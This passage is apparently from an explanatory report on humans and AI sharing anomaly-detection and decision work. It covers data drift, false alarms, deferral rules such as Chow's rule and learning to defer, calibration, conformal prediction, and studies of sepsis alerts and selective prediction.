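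False alarms are also common, because harmless events can look very unusual. In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) monitored the electrical supply of a Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves patterned fabric. The data covered about 260,000 events and included three episodes of real trouble. The loom often stood idle, and its electrical readings then fell to near their baseline. Detectors could easily mistake these changes for faults and raise many false alarms, so the team added a simple rule to suppress alerts when the loom was idle.

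Even with this rule, the four detectors gave very different results. Each one's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal reading a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, and guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 97.7%, and the other three scored 45.8%, 11.6% and 7.6%. The worst one therefore rated normal operation as more abnormal than the faults more than 90% of the time. Reversing its scores would have made it a good detector, but only someone who already knew which readings were faults could have known to do that.

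Combining the four detectors raised the AUC to 99.5%. Engineers then reviewed readable rules that the software had derived from the sensor data. After the first episode, they kept a rule for high current with a drop in voltage. The second episode also showed high current with a distorted waveform, so they added a rule for that pattern. The two rules were enough to describe the third episode. Having the detector flag anomalies and people record what they were is a sensible division of work. But three episodes on one loom are little evidence of how often later episodes would need new rules.

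### Moving the baseline

One remedy for drift is to keep recalculating what is normal. If the plant compares each pump with its own average over the past 30 days, the new sensor mounts cause trouble for at most a month. After that, the average includes only readings from the new mounts, and the false-alarm and hit rates return to their original levels.

The moving average also hides faults that grow slowly. Suppose a bearing wears so gradually that the pump's score rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day. Measured against a fixed baseline, the average score passes the threshold of 2.05 on day 41. A 30-day average lags about 15 days behind a steady rise, so measured against it, the pump's average score is never more than about 0.8 standard deviations above normal. After 100 days the score has risen by five standard deviations, and the software still classifies the pump as healthy. With this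 window, only a fault that grows by more than about 0.13 standard deviations a day will push the average score over the threshold.

A longer window catches slower faults but takes longer to adapt to harmless changes. With a window of about 82 days, the bearing's reading would eventually reach the threshold, but the new mounts could cause false alarms for most of three months. No window length solves the problem, because the software receives only a rising number, which doesn't identify the cause.

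The same choice appears in the loom system, which can rescale its detectors' scores using either all past scores or a recent window. The engineers' rules also depend on a baseline, because they define high current as the top 0.5% of readings and a voltage drop as anything below 85% of the median. If somebody recalculated these limits from recent data while the motor was slowly deteriorating, the threshold for high current would rise along with the current.

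Some comparisons can separate the two causes. New mounts shift the readings from all the pumps on the same day, while a worn bearing shifts the readings from one. The plant could therefore compare each pump with its own past and with the other pumps. It could also keep the original baseline alongside the moving one and send a technician whenever the two differ by much. Neither check is complete. For example, a bad batch of bearings fitted to all the pumps in the same week would wear out together and look like a change in the sensors.

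*PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Visa, where a new version of a fraud-detection model takes at least several months to release but the behaviour of cards and merchants can change within weeks. The team left four existing models unchanged and built a separate store of behaviour records, which a scheduled job can update every week. The records cover each card's past year of spending and the usual behaviour of groups of similar merchants and locations. A small additional model combines these records with the original model's score.

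The records help because a payment can be unusual for its kind of merchant but ordinary for the card, or the reverse. One money transfer looked normal for its kind of merchant but very unusual for the card, and it was a real anomaly. Another payment, of more than $500, was far above the merchant group's usual level, but the card's own record gave little reason to suspect it. The system withdrew its alert, which was false.

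In live use, the system improved Visa's main business metric, whose definition is confidential, by between 8.9% and 14.2% over the four models alone. The results don't measure the benefit of weekly updates, because Fang and colleagues used the same records throughout the test. There is some indirect evidence for updating, since the metric improved less for all four models when they took three of the five types of record from the previous week's build. They say that weekly updates still need to be compared directly with fixed records.

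As with the worn bearing, frequent updates can make a problem look normal. Visa may learn only much later whether a payment was fraudulent, so a new kind of fraud can enter the behaviour records as ordinary spending before anyone reports it. Each weekly build must pass checks before it goes live, including checks that its format and groups still match the scoring model. Those two checks protect against a broken update, but they would not reveal fraud recorded as ordinary spending.

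### How people use a model on unfamiliar data

In most of the laboratory studies described earlier, the aid stayed equally accurate throughout. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, criticized a related practice in research on people working with AI. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test people with the other. Liu and colleagues call this a best case for the AI because the test cases resemble the ones it learned from. This may be one reason why people working with AI so rarely outperform the AI alone in such experiments.

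Liu and colleagues (2021) ran large randomised experiments on three tasks and found a clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar examples. They also let participants explore the model's reasoning interactively. Participants then considered the AI more useful, but their decisions improved little, and Liu and colleagues warn that such explanations may reinforce people's existing biases. That is a particular concern after a shift, when users most need to notice that the advice has become worse. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied reliance under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes.

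The later paper *Warnings and Endorsements* starts from the premise that people should adjust an AI's prediction more when a case is unlike the training data, because the AI is more likely to be wrong there. It proposes that people in fact adjust about as much in familiar cases as in unfamiliar ones. This would be another form of the sluggishness seen in the signal-detection experiments.

People need to see many outcomes before they can detect a decline in an aid's accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Someone who learned the true answer every time and kept perfect count would need about 20 cases on average before the evidence favoured 70% over 90% by 20 to 1. That would take two days for a technician who repairs ten pumps a day, but ten years for a doctor who sees a rare disease twice a year.

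Telling people when a case is unfamiliar is quicker. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned a measure of how far a case departs from the training data into a confidence score and showed it to users of health software. Participants relied on results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. Such a score may be more useful than the confidence display in the ship experiment because it gives people information they lack. Its value depends on the system's ability to recognise unfamiliar cases, and the dissolving seals show that this isn't guaranteed.

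### When the same change misleads the person

An alerting design depends on a person to catch the system's errors, so it matters whether a shift affects the person too. In this example, a technician and an aid each have a d′ of 1, half of the cases are faults, and both kinds of error are equally serious. The technician uses the ideal pair of thresholds, but then the aid's readings drift by one standard deviation without anyone knowing. The table compares a technician who listens to the pump, and so has separate evidence, with one who watches a second display connected to the same drifting sensor. The last column shows how often the aid's answer matches the one the technician would give alone.

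| Situation | Accuracy of the aid alone | Accuracy of the pair | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 69% | 74% | 57% |
| Drift affects only the aid | 62% | 71% | 55% |
| Drift affects both | 62% | 62% | 72% |

With separate evidence, the technician prevents most of the damage, and the pair still does slightly better than the technician would alone, at 69%. With a shared sensor, the pair does no better than the drifting aid. The technician and the aid also agree more often than before, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the pair had improved.

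Whether a person's errors stay independent of the software's after a shift therefore depends mostly on where the person gets their evidence. Similar experience may also lead to shared errors. If the technician and the software both learned from worn bearings and bent shafts, both may put bearings first when the fault is an air leak.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what a person can safely do with an AI whose accuracy on a new task is unknown. If the person knows exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them is useful. After the data change, the person no longer knows this, but they can still see how closely the AI's forecasts follow their own, because that comparison doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

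Byun and Wilder worked out when giving the AI some positive weight is guaranteed to help. For forecasts with bell-shaped errors, and a person whose own forecasts are well calibrated, their condition can be rearranged into a simple comparison:

lowest plausible Cov(AI forecast, truth) > Cov(AI forecast, person's forecast)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. The person must be confident that the AI follows the truth more closely than it follows them.

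Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, and each explains half of the variation in outcomes. If their errors are independent, the AI's covariance with the truth is twice its covariance with the person's forecasts. The person could then allow for a fall of up to half in the AI's covariance with the truth and still be sure to gain from using it. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the person can allow for a fall of only a tenth. A shift in the data gives the person reason to allow for a fall, and shared errors greatly reduce how large a fall they can allow for.

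Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of forecasts. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the errors of human experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96. On 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and the smaller GPT-5-mini had predicted the size of each effect, the correlation was 0.22. Adding the AI's forecasts to well-calibrated human ones did not help on ForecastBench and reduced the squared error by about 3% on the survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also instructed the models to reason differently from people, but this made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts.

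The 0.96 correlation needs some caution because part of it comes from the events themselves. When two forecasters both say 50% and the event happens, both are off by half in the same direction, however independently they reasoned. The ForecastBench scores are also odd. The average squared error was 0.51 for the experts and 0.45 for GPT-5, although always answering 50% would score 0.25 or better. Telling GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, cut its error by more than half. The survey experiments seem to be a better guide, and their errors overlapped only modestly.

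Byun and Wilder also tested whether a weighting fitted on some topics works on another. They fitted a formula that combined the human and AI forecasts on all topics but one, then applied it to the topic left out. For comparison, they fitted the same formula to part of the left-out topic and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the ten survey topics.

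| Topic left out | Formula from other topics | Formula from the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 |
| Framing | 12.26 | 12.01 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 |

The borrowed formula did worse on seven of the ten survey topics, and on two of those its error was more than six times as large. It did better on the other three, and on two of the four topics in ForecastBench. A user could immediately observe changes in how the human and AI forecasts moved together, but these changes did not reliably show which topics the formula would do badly on.

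These results are noisy because the 43 experiments include only a few on each topic. The formula also includes a constant, so some of the loss may come from differences in the average effect between topics rather than from trust in the AI. Still, the test resembles what happens when experienced users keep applying the trust they learned on old cases after the data change. That level of trust may be about right or badly wrong.

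### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In early 2020, the mix of patients in US hospitals changed suddenly. Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts across four health systems before and after each system's first case of COVID-19. They applied the same threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

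| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more among smaller ones. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

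The staff noticed this drift without any statistical test, but its cause is harder to establish. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%, with no change in the number of alerts. The remaining rise to 21%, and the 410 extra alerts a day, must have come from sicker patients or from the model misclassifying COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody can tell from their figures how much each contributed, or how many useful warnings Michigan lost by switching the alerts off.

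Even correct alerts might have led to the wrong treatment. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. A doctor who receives only an alert can look at the patient and decide that the usual response doesn't apply. A system that also recommended antibiotics would have based its advice for each new patient on the old assumption until somebody changed it.

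A statement from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI, recommends watching for sudden increases in alerts, both to protect overworked staff and to check whether a shift has made the model less accurate. In the statement, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, adds that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. The downward drift in the pump example suggests watching for sudden decreases too, since nurses would not report having too few alerts.

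The data can also change when a model moves to another hospital, even if nothing changes over time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the Epic model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, its performance varied widely between institutions, and staff still had to handle many low-precision alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

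## Can a system tell which cases it should hand to a person?

A system can also settle the cases it is confident enough about and only raise an alert about the rest, leaving them to a person. Leaving a case to a person is known as deferral. The security filters that close most alerts without review already work this way. This mixed design saves people's time on the easy cases, but only if the software can recognise the hard ones.

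### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and handing a case to a person costs c. If the system's most likely answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore decide only when

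1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c

Each case adds its own cost to the total, so picking the cheaper option case by case also gives the lowest total.

Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and handing a case to a person counts as a loss of 0.1. The break-even point is then 90%, so the system should hand over a case when it is less sure than that. If it decides the case itself, its expected loss is 0.15 when it is 85% sure and 0.05 when it is 95% sure.

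With two possible answers, the rule creates three zones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and hands the case to a person otherwise.

Errors often differ in cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, in which the system finds the answer with the lowest expected cost and hands the case over if abstaining would cost less. At the pump plant, suppose a technician's visit costs 1, a missed failing reading costs 275 (the ratio implied by the alert threshold), and a needless automatic shutdown costs 20. The software should then leave a pump alone if the chance of a fault is below about 0.36%, shut it down if the chance is above 95%, and send a technician otherwise.

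On the plant's scale, those limits are scores of 2.05 and 4.62. The lower one is the plant's existing alert threshold. If the readings follow a bell curve, the upper one would catch one of the ten failing readings a day and stop a healthy pump about once every seven weeks. The other 208 or so alerts would still go to the technicians. If they can't keep up, handing over one more case costs more than a visit, so the lower limit should rise and the upper one should fall.

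### Comparing the system with a particular person

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, regardless of whether the person can answer correctly. Suppose the software is right about 80% of leaks and 80% of electrical faults, and is equally confident about both. A technician is right about 95% of leaks but only 60% of electrical faults. Chow's rule would treat the two kinds of fault alike, handing over both or neither. If they are equally common, the software alone gets 80% right and the technician alone gets 77.5% right, but handing over only the leaks gets 87.5% right.

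Learning to defer is a way of finding such a division from data. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace it to Madras and colleagues (2018), who showed that allowing for the person's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness compared with a fixed rejection rule. The test is whether this person would do better on this case. The system hands over when

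probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the system's best answer is right

The comparison can also include the person's time. If that time adds a loss of 0.06 per case and the person is wrong 4% of the time, the expected loss from a handover is 0.10, as in the example above. If the person is wrong 20% of the time on some kind of case, the expected loss rises to 0.26, and a system with 85% confidence should decide the case itself.

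Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a method for training the classifier and the handover rule together. The software produces a score for each possible answer and one for "defer". Training raises the score of the true answer in every case, and the "defer" score only when the person was right. In use, the software defers if the "defer" score is at least as high as all the others. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the rule above.

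The training data must therefore include the readings, the true answer and the person's own answer for each case. Most organisations have records of the readings and the true answers, but they seldom have the person's answers for both easy and hard cases. An answer given after seeing the software's advice cannot replace an independent one.

### When the person changes

The division of work at the plant can fail when either the technician or the software becomes less accurate. If the technician is tired and gets only 70% of leaks right, the old rule still sends every leak to the technician, and overall accuracy falls to 75%, below what the software would achieve alone. If new wiring cuts the software's accuracy on electrical faults to 50%, the rule still assigns those faults to the software, although the technician would now do better.

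Changes of the first kind can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They tested two ways to adapt the handover rule to such changes. One learns a separate rule for each position in a working session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case and takes as input whether the person's last checked answer was right.

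Mou and colleagues simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators. The recurrent version raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a fixed rule. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to confirm with 200 answers per annotator. Both versions also did better than a fixed rule on chest X-rays and on abusive posts, again with simulated people. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

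Most of the gain came from learning when the person's accuracy predictably changes. Without feedback on whether the person was right, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even for a 15-point drop it added only about 0.6 points. The method is therefore good at anticipating regular declines, such as afternoon fatigue, but much less able to correct for unexpected ones.

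Another limitation is that the system learns whether the person was right only on cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired technician, it can't detect that the technician has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check. They also assume that the task stays the same, and warn that taking work away from a tired person reduces oversight if the system is also wrong.

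*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that learns who should receive each case as cases arrive, without a separate training period. In one test, two artificial experts gradually swapped their areas of knowledge while a third guessed at random, and the share of cases each received changed as their skills did. Like the annotators' drift, this was a change in the experts. If the data change instead, the system's own probabilities may no longer be reliable.

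### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that answers it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. Chow's rule depends on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that estimating these probabilities is especially difficult with deep neural networks.

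The requirement is somewhat weaker than it sounds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case is on. With a threshold of 80%, a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. A system can therefore overstate probabilities that are already above the threshold and still hand over the right cases.

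When measurements drift, a system can misjudge which cases to hand to a person. Suppose the software that chose between replacing bearings and straightening a shaft keeps a case only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. In normal conditions, it keeps 79% of cases and gets 1.6% of those wrong. After its measurement drifts by one standard deviation, it keeps 74% and gets 7.4% of those wrong. It hands over only slightly more cases, but errors among the cases no person sees are more than four times as common. The error rate is highest for bent shafts, at 21% of those it keeps.

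The plant could find this out by having a technician check a random sample of the cases the software kept. In a sample of 100, the technician would expect to find one or two errors before the drift and about seven after it. The plant could then recalibrate by adjusting the software's stated probabilities to match recent results. Checking only the cases the software hands over would miss the overconfident ones, which it keeps.

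### Unfamiliar cases

Recalibration doesn't help with a fault that is missing from the software's list. As with the air leak, the software can give a wrong diagnosis a probability near 100%, because it only compares the listed faults with one another.

*A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in security software, which classifies new kinds of attack as known ones. It proposes a separate program, the rejector, that scores how closely a case resembles the known kinds and sends poor matches to a person. Nobody yet has examples of unknown attacks to train the rejector on, so it has to learn a boundary around the known kinds.

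Tariq and colleagues tested this by withholding some categories from the software. On its own, it classified 37% of cases correctly on an image dataset and 33% on a network intrusion dataset. Handing poor matches to a simulated expert raised these figures to 65% and 35%. The small gain on intrusions fits their concern that experts may not recognise a new attack either. When the simulated expert could investigate further with an AI collaborator, accuracy rose to as much as 81% and 96%.

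Chow's rule can be extended to cover unfamiliar cases. The derivation in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) leads to this condition for handing a case over:

r + o × e ≥ c

Here r is the expected loss from an error if the case is familiar, o is the odds that the case is unfamiliar, e is the extra loss from answering an unfamiliar case instead of handing it over, and c is the loss from handing over a familiar case. If no unfamiliar cases can appear, o is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Suppose the system is 95% confident, so that r is 0.05, while c is 0.1 and e is 0.9. The system should then hand over the case if the chance that it is unfamiliar is more than about 5%.

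Those odds are hard to calculate because somebody must know how common unfamiliar cases are and what readings they produce. Any useful detector has to accept some readings as familiar, or it would hand over everything. A new fault might produce exactly those readings, as the dissolving seals nearly did, and the detector would then miss it. More data on known faults would not solve this, because they don't show which readings the next fault will produce.

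*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) gives a condition that must hold before any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, and proves that in some settings no method can. Some of the assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may fail in practice, and the paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning to be possible in several practical settings.

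Assuming something about which new faults can appear can restore a guarantee on how many are caught. For example, if every new fault moves the measurement by at least five standard deviations, the simple anomaly detector from the previous section will catch at least 99.6% of them. This guarantee no longer holds if a new fault can move the measurement by any amount, including none.

Weakening the guarantee also helps. Under a uniform guarantee, a fixed number of training examples is enough for every situation the theory allows, while under a non-uniform one the number can depend on the situation. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this change turns several of the negative results into positive ones, and they provide learning algorithms for those cases. The weaker guarantee is less useful to a plant manager, who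 may not know which situation the plant is in, and therefore how many examples are enough.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

With conformal prediction, a system can give a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, instead of one answer and a probability. It works even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it takes its threshold from past errors.

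Suppose the plant has records of 99 repairs that it did not use to train the software. For each repair, the plant calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the software gave to the true cause, so a high score means the software gave the true cause a low probability. The plant takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For the next repair, the software lists every cause with a score at or below that threshold. The list will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time.

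The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 100 cases were equally likely to come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This suggests a simple mixed design in which the software acts when the list has one entry and calls a person when it has several. However, the guarantee covers the average over all cases, not the one-entry lists alone. If 60% of lists have one entry and all the errors fall there, one in six automatic decisions will be wrong even though 90% of all lists contain the correct answer.

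Drift breaks the assumption because new scores tend to rank higher than old ones. In the example with bearings and shafts, lists built to contain the true fault 95% of the time would contain it only 87% of the time after a drift of one standard deviation, and 74% of the time for bent shafts.

A narrower assumption can sometimes replace one that no longer holds. If the plant starts running more pumps at high flow, old and new cases are no longer exchangeable overall, but they may still be exchangeable within the high-flow and low-flow groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group then restores the guarantee in each, whatever the mix. This doesn't work for the new sensor mounts, which change the readings within every group. For changes of that kind, the plant needs the true answers to recent cases so it can keep adjusting the threshold.

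### Building the set together

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a list that a person starts and the software revises. A technician might write "worn bearing or bent shaft", and the software can then remove an entry or add another. The method aims to rarely remove the true cause when the technician has listed it, and to often add it when the technician has missed it.

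They prove that the best list uses two thresholds on the software's probabilities, one for answers the person proposed and another for answers the person left out. This reverses the alerting calculation, because the software sets its threshold according to what the person proposed.

The fixed version sets both thresholds from past cases, one from cases where the person's list contained the truth and one from cases where it didn't. In a test with very noisy images in 16 categories, lists of the two labels that people chose most often contained the right one 80% of the time. Noorani and colleagues set the method to keep the right label in 95% of the cases where the list had it and to add it in 70% of the cases where it was missing. The revised lists contained the right label 90% of the time and were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels. Without the people's lists, the software needed an average of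 1.65 labels to match that rate.

The guarantee for this version again depends on exchangeability, which a change in the person's behavior can break as easily as a change in the data. A technician who has learned that the software is good at finding extra causes may start writing shorter lists. The difficult cases then move from one group to the other, and the old thresholds no longer suit either group.

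The online version receives the true answer after every case and then adjusts one of two thresholds. If the person's list contained the true answer, it adjusts the threshold for proposed answers. Otherwise, it adjusts the threshold for added ones. Suppose the target is to lose 5% of the correct answers people propose, and the step size is 0.02. The threshold loosens by 0.019 each time the software removes a correct answer and tightens by 0.001 each time it keeps one. One error therefore balances 19 successes, so the error rate settles at one in 20.

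This works for any sequence of cases, without assumptions about how the data or the person will change, but the guarantee applies only to the long-run average. With the figures above, Noorani and colleagues' formula limits the gap between the actual and target error rates to 51 divided by the number of cases in which the person's list was right. After 1,000 such cases, the error rate is guaranteed only to be within about 5 percentage points of the target, so it could be 10% instead of 5%. After 10,000, it is within about half a point. A larger step reduces the number of cases needed but makes the lists fluctuate more.

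To compare the versions, Noorani and colleagues set the thresholds in one condition and then changed the condition.

| Change | Thresholds set on | Later cases | Fixed version | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The least noisy images | Very noisy images, then less noisy ones | Drifted from its targets and did not recover | Stayed close to its targets |
| Human strategy | Lists of one answer | Lists of two answers, then three | Drifted from its targets and did not recover | Stayed close to its targets |

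The pattern was the same when the later images came from categories absent from the cases used to set the thresholds, but those categories were still among the 16 the software could name. Neither version can list an air leak as a cause if the software has no entry for air leaks.

The simulated people were also less adaptable than real ones. Noorani and colleagues built the lists from annotators' existing labels, so nobody saw or responded to the software's revisions, and the change in strategy was scripted. The online version also receives the true answer before the next case arrives. A technician who opens the pump may know the cause within an hour, but Visa can wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and the thresholds would be out of date during that time.

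### What to tell the person

When a system hands over a case, it usually still has a best guess, which it can show to the person or withhold. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of showing it. In the study, 198 people recruited online judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, although participants did not know it had deferred on every one. Each photograph came with the system's guess, a message that the system had deferred, both or neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The two figures for a visible guess are estimates from the averages in the paper.

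| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the system had deferred helped, perhaps because they concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image. Showing them the system's guess did harm. On its own, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with no message, while a correct one raised it by 5.1.

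Such a guess must be right more than 63% of the time to help on average, according to the earlier formula for whether a recommendation is worth adding. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the guesses were right exactly half the time, which exaggerates the harm. But across all the images the system deferred, its guesses were right only 58% of the time, which is still too low. This problem is likely to be common, because a system that defers well hands over the cases it guesses poorly.

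The asymmetry between right and wrong guesses arose because participants tended to have more difficulty with the images that the system got wrong, and they followed the guess more when they were unsure. Without seeing a guess, they were right on 66% of the images that the system got right, but on only 51% of those it got wrong. Correct guesses therefore mostly confirmed what participants already thought, while wrong guesses tended to appear when participants were easiest to sway.

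*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI system can affect clinicians' decisions even when it withholds its prediction. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who were described in writing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of them or none, and the system made a separate prediction for each condition. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions where the system withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction.

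| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments, as a share of cases without the condition | Missed treatments, as a share of cases with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have read "defers" as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had first confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the predictions still shown for other conditions drew attention away from the condition without one. This kind of distraction did not arise with the wildlife photographs, where the system had only one thing to predict.

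The comparison with unaided work is imperfect because clinicians always saw the unaided patients first, and some may have tired or hurried later. Comparing the two AI groups avoids this problem, and withholding wrong predictions did not reduce missed treatments there. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher than in unaided work for clinicians who had used decision support before, and 13 points higher for those who hadn't. Practice with decision support may remove this increase, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

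For a case with one question, these results favour telling the person that the system has deferred and hiding its guess. For several related questions, it might be better to ask for a judgement on all of them before showing any prediction, since Kunar's students missed fewer tumours when they answered before seeing the prompts. Jabbour and colleagues required a rating for every condition, but only after showing the other predictions. None of these studies tested deferral with all the judgements collected first.

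### Seeing only the hard cases

Deferral also changes the person's job. In the wildlife system, the AI would settle about 99% of the images and leave some 1,000 a month for people, cutting their work from about 300 hours to at most three. But the remaining images are harder, and each takes five to ten seconds, compared with about one second for an easy image. Participants who saw only deferred images were right on 58% to 62% of them, while individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of an ordinary mix. The participants were different people and the images were a special selection, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Still, a manager who used the 96% to predict people's accuracy on deferred cases would greatly overestimate it.

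The mix of correct answers also differs among deferred cases. About 30% of all the camera images contained an animal, but 46% of the deferred ones did. At the pump plant, one reading in 1,000 comes from a failing pump, compared with about one in 26 of those between the two limits. Someone used to the full stream should therefore require less evidence before reporting a fault in a deferred case. People usually adjust such thresholds too little, so telling them the base rate among deferred cases would help.

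The effects of doing this work for months are less clear, because the wildlife survey took under half an hour and the clinicians saw only nine patients each. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the system had withheld a prediction (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). People who never see ordinary cases might also lose their sense of what is ordinary, as people can lose practice when automation does the routine work. Mixing in a random sample of cases that the software would have kept would provide some of that practice, and the plant needs the same sample to check whether the software is still calibrated.

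## When should a system act without waiting for a person?

Handing a case to a person takes time. A technician may need 20 minutes to reach a pump, and a driver may need more than a second to look up and brake. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the alert is to be true, how bad a needless action would be, how much harm the delay does, and how well the person can tell a real event from a false alert.

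### Acting at once or checking first

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Like signal detection theory, it compares expected costs. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and the base rate of failures. The same reasoning applies when a system has raised an alert and can either act on it or have a person check first.

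Let p be the chance that the alert is true, which for a whole class of alerts is its precision. If the system acts at once, the only loss comes from acting on a false alert, which costs F. The expected cost is

(1 − p)F

Checking first costs c for the investigation. If the event is real, the delay does harm D, and the person may also dismiss the event by mistake, with probability m and a further cost of L. If the alert is false, the person may confirm it by mistake, with probability f, and the needless action then goes ahead at a cost of F. The expected cost of checking is

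c + p(D + mL) + (1 − p)fF

Acting at once is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(1 − f)F < c + p(D + mL)

The left side is the loss from needless actions that a check would prevent. The right side is the loss from the check itself, including harm from delays and from real events that the person dismisses.

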